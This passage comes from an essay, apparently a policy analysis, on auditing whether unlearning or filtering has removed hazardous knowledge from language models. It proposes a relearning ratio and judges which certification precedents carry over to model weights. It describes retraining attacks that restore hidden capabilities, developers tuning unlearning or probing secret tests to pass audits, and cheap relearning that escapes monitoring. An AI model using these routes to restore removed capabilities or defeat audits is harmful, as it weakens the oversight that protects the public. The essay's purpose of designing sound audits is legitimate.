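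One candidate is the cost of relearning, compared with a model that never had the knowledge:

relearning ratio = (training that restores the knowledge) / (training that teaches it to a model that never had it)

A ratio near 0 means that most of the knowledge was only hidden, while a ratio of 1 means that the model has no head start. Using a ratio answers Deeb and Roger's objection that the number of retraining steps alone can't show whether knowledge was hidden or gone, because there is nothing to compare it with.

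The comparison is essential because the raw numbers vary so much. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up in biology. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a filtered model in a medical experiment needed only 100,000 tokens. The experiments used different models, subjects and target scores.

These are the ratios that follow from the published results:

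| Experiment | Model tested | Model that never had the knowledge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Unlearned | Filtered by word | 0.08 |
| Rathi and Radford | Unlearned | Filtered by document | 0.67 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Unlearned | Filtered by document | 0.14–0.15 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology part removed | Filtered by document | 1.0–1.1 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered, then unlearned | Filtered by document | 1.5 |
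| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered and suppressed during training | Filtered by document | 20 |

The first two rows describe the same unlearned model. Its ratio is eight times higher when the reference is the loosely filtered model, which had learned some medicine from the documents that remained after filtering. A developer would therefore prefer a loosely filtered reference, so the regulator has to specify how the reference model is made.

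Making the reference model can take as much computation as training the original. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) avoids this by auditing only data that a developer added in a short final round of training, which the auditor can repeat without the deleted records. For the rest of the training data, an auditor could use smaller models, but the ratio changes with model size. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, it rose from 3 for the smallest model to 20 for the largest.

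A ratio of 20 implies that the method must have made medicine harder to learn, since a model can't have less medical knowledge than one never trained on the subject. The result is still useful, but a high ratio doesn't guarantee that relearning takes much text. Restoring the knowledge took 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. The ratio also depends on the test. After a longer attack, the suppressed model did about as well on medical questions as one filtered by word.

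Developers could also design unlearning methods to score well on the measure. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning an explicit goal. A defense tuned to the official test may not stop someone who trains the model differently. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a method intended to resist retraining, and they recovered the hidden facts after searching more thoroughly for training settings.

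The ratio is therefore useful as one entry on a certificate, beside the model's score after the attack and the attack's price.

### What a model can work out for itself

One objection to borrowing from other fields is that a missile stays destroyed once a crew has cut it up, but a model can infer what nobody taught it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a model trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then name the city as Paris and answer questions about it. Roland and colleagues trained a model without any children's stories about deadlines, yet it predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does 65% of the way through its training.

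*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. A certificate guaranteeing that the capability cannot emerge would therefore be unfounded.

Certificates in other fields also leave open the possibility that what was removed could be recovered or rebuilt. They address how much time and money that would take. A laboratory with unlimited money might recover data from a purged drive, and a government can rebuild a chemical weapons plant. One of the IAEA's tests for South Africa's bomb parts was that restoring them would be no faster or cheaper than starting again. A relearning ratio of 1 is the same standard applied to a model.

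This reply keeps certification possible, but the ratio still doesn't measure danger. If a model that never saw the documents can infer their contents, an unlearned model might have a ratio of 1 and still give dangerous answers. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) makes a similar point about retrained models, which may answer correctly by generalizing from other data. The regulator therefore also has to test what the model can do, regardless of how it learned to do it.

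The test should include documents and search tools if users will have them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. An additional safeguard blocked this, but no model withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

### Levels of effort and expiry dates

Clear, Purge and Destroy are useful because adversaries differ in equipment, time and money, as do people who attack models. The equivalent of Clear would cover someone who can only type questions, and the equivalent of Purge would cover someone who can retrain the weights on a stated budget. Destroy has no equivalent, since the model has to remain usable. Roland and colleagues already state such a budget, about half a million tokens of retraining per subject, and warn that an adversary with a much larger one could partly restore the capability even in a filtered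 model.

A certificate for a model that customers can only query might reasonably cover only the first level, but it would no longer be enough if someone stole the weights.

Experts who certify health records sometimes put an expiry date on the certificate because the world changes even though the records don't. Downloaded weights don't change either, but a model on a company's servers may. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) returned to four models a year after auditing them for fairness. Their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. The fourth had kept its name but no longer behaved as the audit had recorded. A certificate should therefore identify the file by its hash and expire on a set date or when the file changes, whichever comes first.

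### Testing the weights, not the answers

A reviewer can find hidden text in a PDF because software can read everything in the file. An auditor can also get all of a model's weights, but nobody can find a fact by reading the numbers. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that even measuring how much unlearning changed the weights can mislead, since a large change may have damaged the wrong weights and a small, well-placed one may resist relearning.

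Checking only a model's answers cannot establish that material has been removed from the model. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods and found none that could at once forget the data, keep other abilities, hide which data had been deleted and give the provider evidence of deletion. The paper's own system does much better on these tests, but it still uses the original model to draft every answer and then rejects drafts that contain deleted material. This may suit some privacy requests. But the material is still in the model, like text left in a file under a drawn black box, so a certificate based on the answers would be misleading.

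The auditor therefore has to attack the weights, so the most useful precedent is the commissioned intruder. Intruder tests work when someone knows the correct answers and can score each attempt. This is easier with a model than with a census, because the tester can write questions with known answers and give each intruder a fresh copy of the model.

OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even after this training, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's own advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high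 risk.

These attackers were very well equipped, so the test was probably demanding. But OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, chose the attackers, the threshold and the reviewers. A regulator would have to appoint at least some of the attackers itself.

### Presuming that the knowledge remains

When surveyors presume that ground is contaminated, a careless survey hurts the owner. A careless test of a model has the opposite effect, because an intruder who makes little effort recovers nothing and the model appears clean.

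Before relying on an intruder's failure to recover a capability, a regulator can test whether the intruder can recover knowledge known to be hidden in a model. Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays in a model, which lowered its score on them to 35%, and their retraining test brought the score back to 83%. An intruder who can't recover knowledge hidden this way shouldn't certify that other knowledge is missing.

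Sampling carries over less well. Surveyors can place a random grid over a field because they know where the field ends, but nobody has a complete list of prompts or attacks to sample from. An auditor could sample from an agreed list of prompts, much as one would sample the blocks of an erased drive, but an adversary can ignore the list and search for a prompt that elicits the capability.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who decides how many independent inspection tests to pay for. Attacks are hard to make independent, since ten attempts based on the same idea may all fail for the same reason. Separate teams using different methods would give better evidence than more runs by one team.

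### Secret questions

The questions for such a test may be dangerous to publish, and a developer who saw them could train the model to fail them. The developer also won't want to hand over its weights. Warhead inspectors had a similar problem, and an information barrier could help here too. A sealed computer would load the weights and the questions, run the test and the retraining, and display only "pass" or "fail".

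The barrier for warheads relied on equipment that both sides could check and on a result simple enough to reveal very little. This approach suits model weights rather well, because the computer can confirm the file's hash and each pass or fail reveals at most one bit about the test questions. A developer who could submit 1,000 slightly different models might still learn a lot about the questions, so the regulator would have to limit the number of attempts. As with warheads, each side would also worry that the other had hidden something in the machine.

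Flaws in a test are harder to notice when its questions are secret. O'Brien and colleagues found that anyone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on a widely used public test of hazardous biology, where random guessing gives 25%. They could discover this because they could read the questions. A secret test would need independent reviewers with permission to read it.

### Reopening the case and watching for a restart

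A reopener is useful only if somebody can still do more work on the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it or run further unlearning on it when a new attack appears. Its licence could require this, and the trigger should include already-known attacks that nobody had tried on this model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the regulator can hold the developer liable or block its next release but can't recall the copies.

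Monitoring in Iraq worked because a new weapons programme would have needed factories, specialists and time. A model can relearn a removed capability with very little of these. The retraining attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two chips, and an inspector could not detect such a small job in a private office. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can monitor what customers train it on and repeat the relearning test after all updates, even harmless ones.

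When anyone can download a model's weights, controlling the training data may be more practical than trying to detect further training. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models mostly still performed poorly on virus families missing from the training data, so restricting access to such data could help, though it would do little about sequences that are already public.

| Mechanism | Property it relied on | Do weights have it? | Verdict |
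|---|---|---|---|
| Stated level of effort | Adversaries differ in money, time and access | Yes | Transfers |
| Commissioned intruder | Someone can score each attempt | Yes, and every intruder can have a fresh copy | Transfers |
| Checking the file | Software can read everything in it | No, but an auditor can retrain a copy | Transfers with changes |
| Time-limited opinion | The file stays the same until the expiry date | Only if the certificate names the exact file | Transfers with changes |
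| Information barrier | A yes or no is enough, and both sides can check the equipment | Largely, if the regulator limits attempts | Transfers with changes |
| Presumption of contamination | A poor survey makes the site fail | No, unless the regulator tests the intruder first | Transfers with changes |
| Random sampling against a limit | The ground has known borders and the hazard has a unit | No | Does not transfer |
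| Reopener | Someone can still do more work | Yes on the developer's servers, no after release | Transfers only before release |
| Monitoring against reconstitution | Rebuilding is slow and visible | Only on the developer's servers | Does not transfer to released weights |
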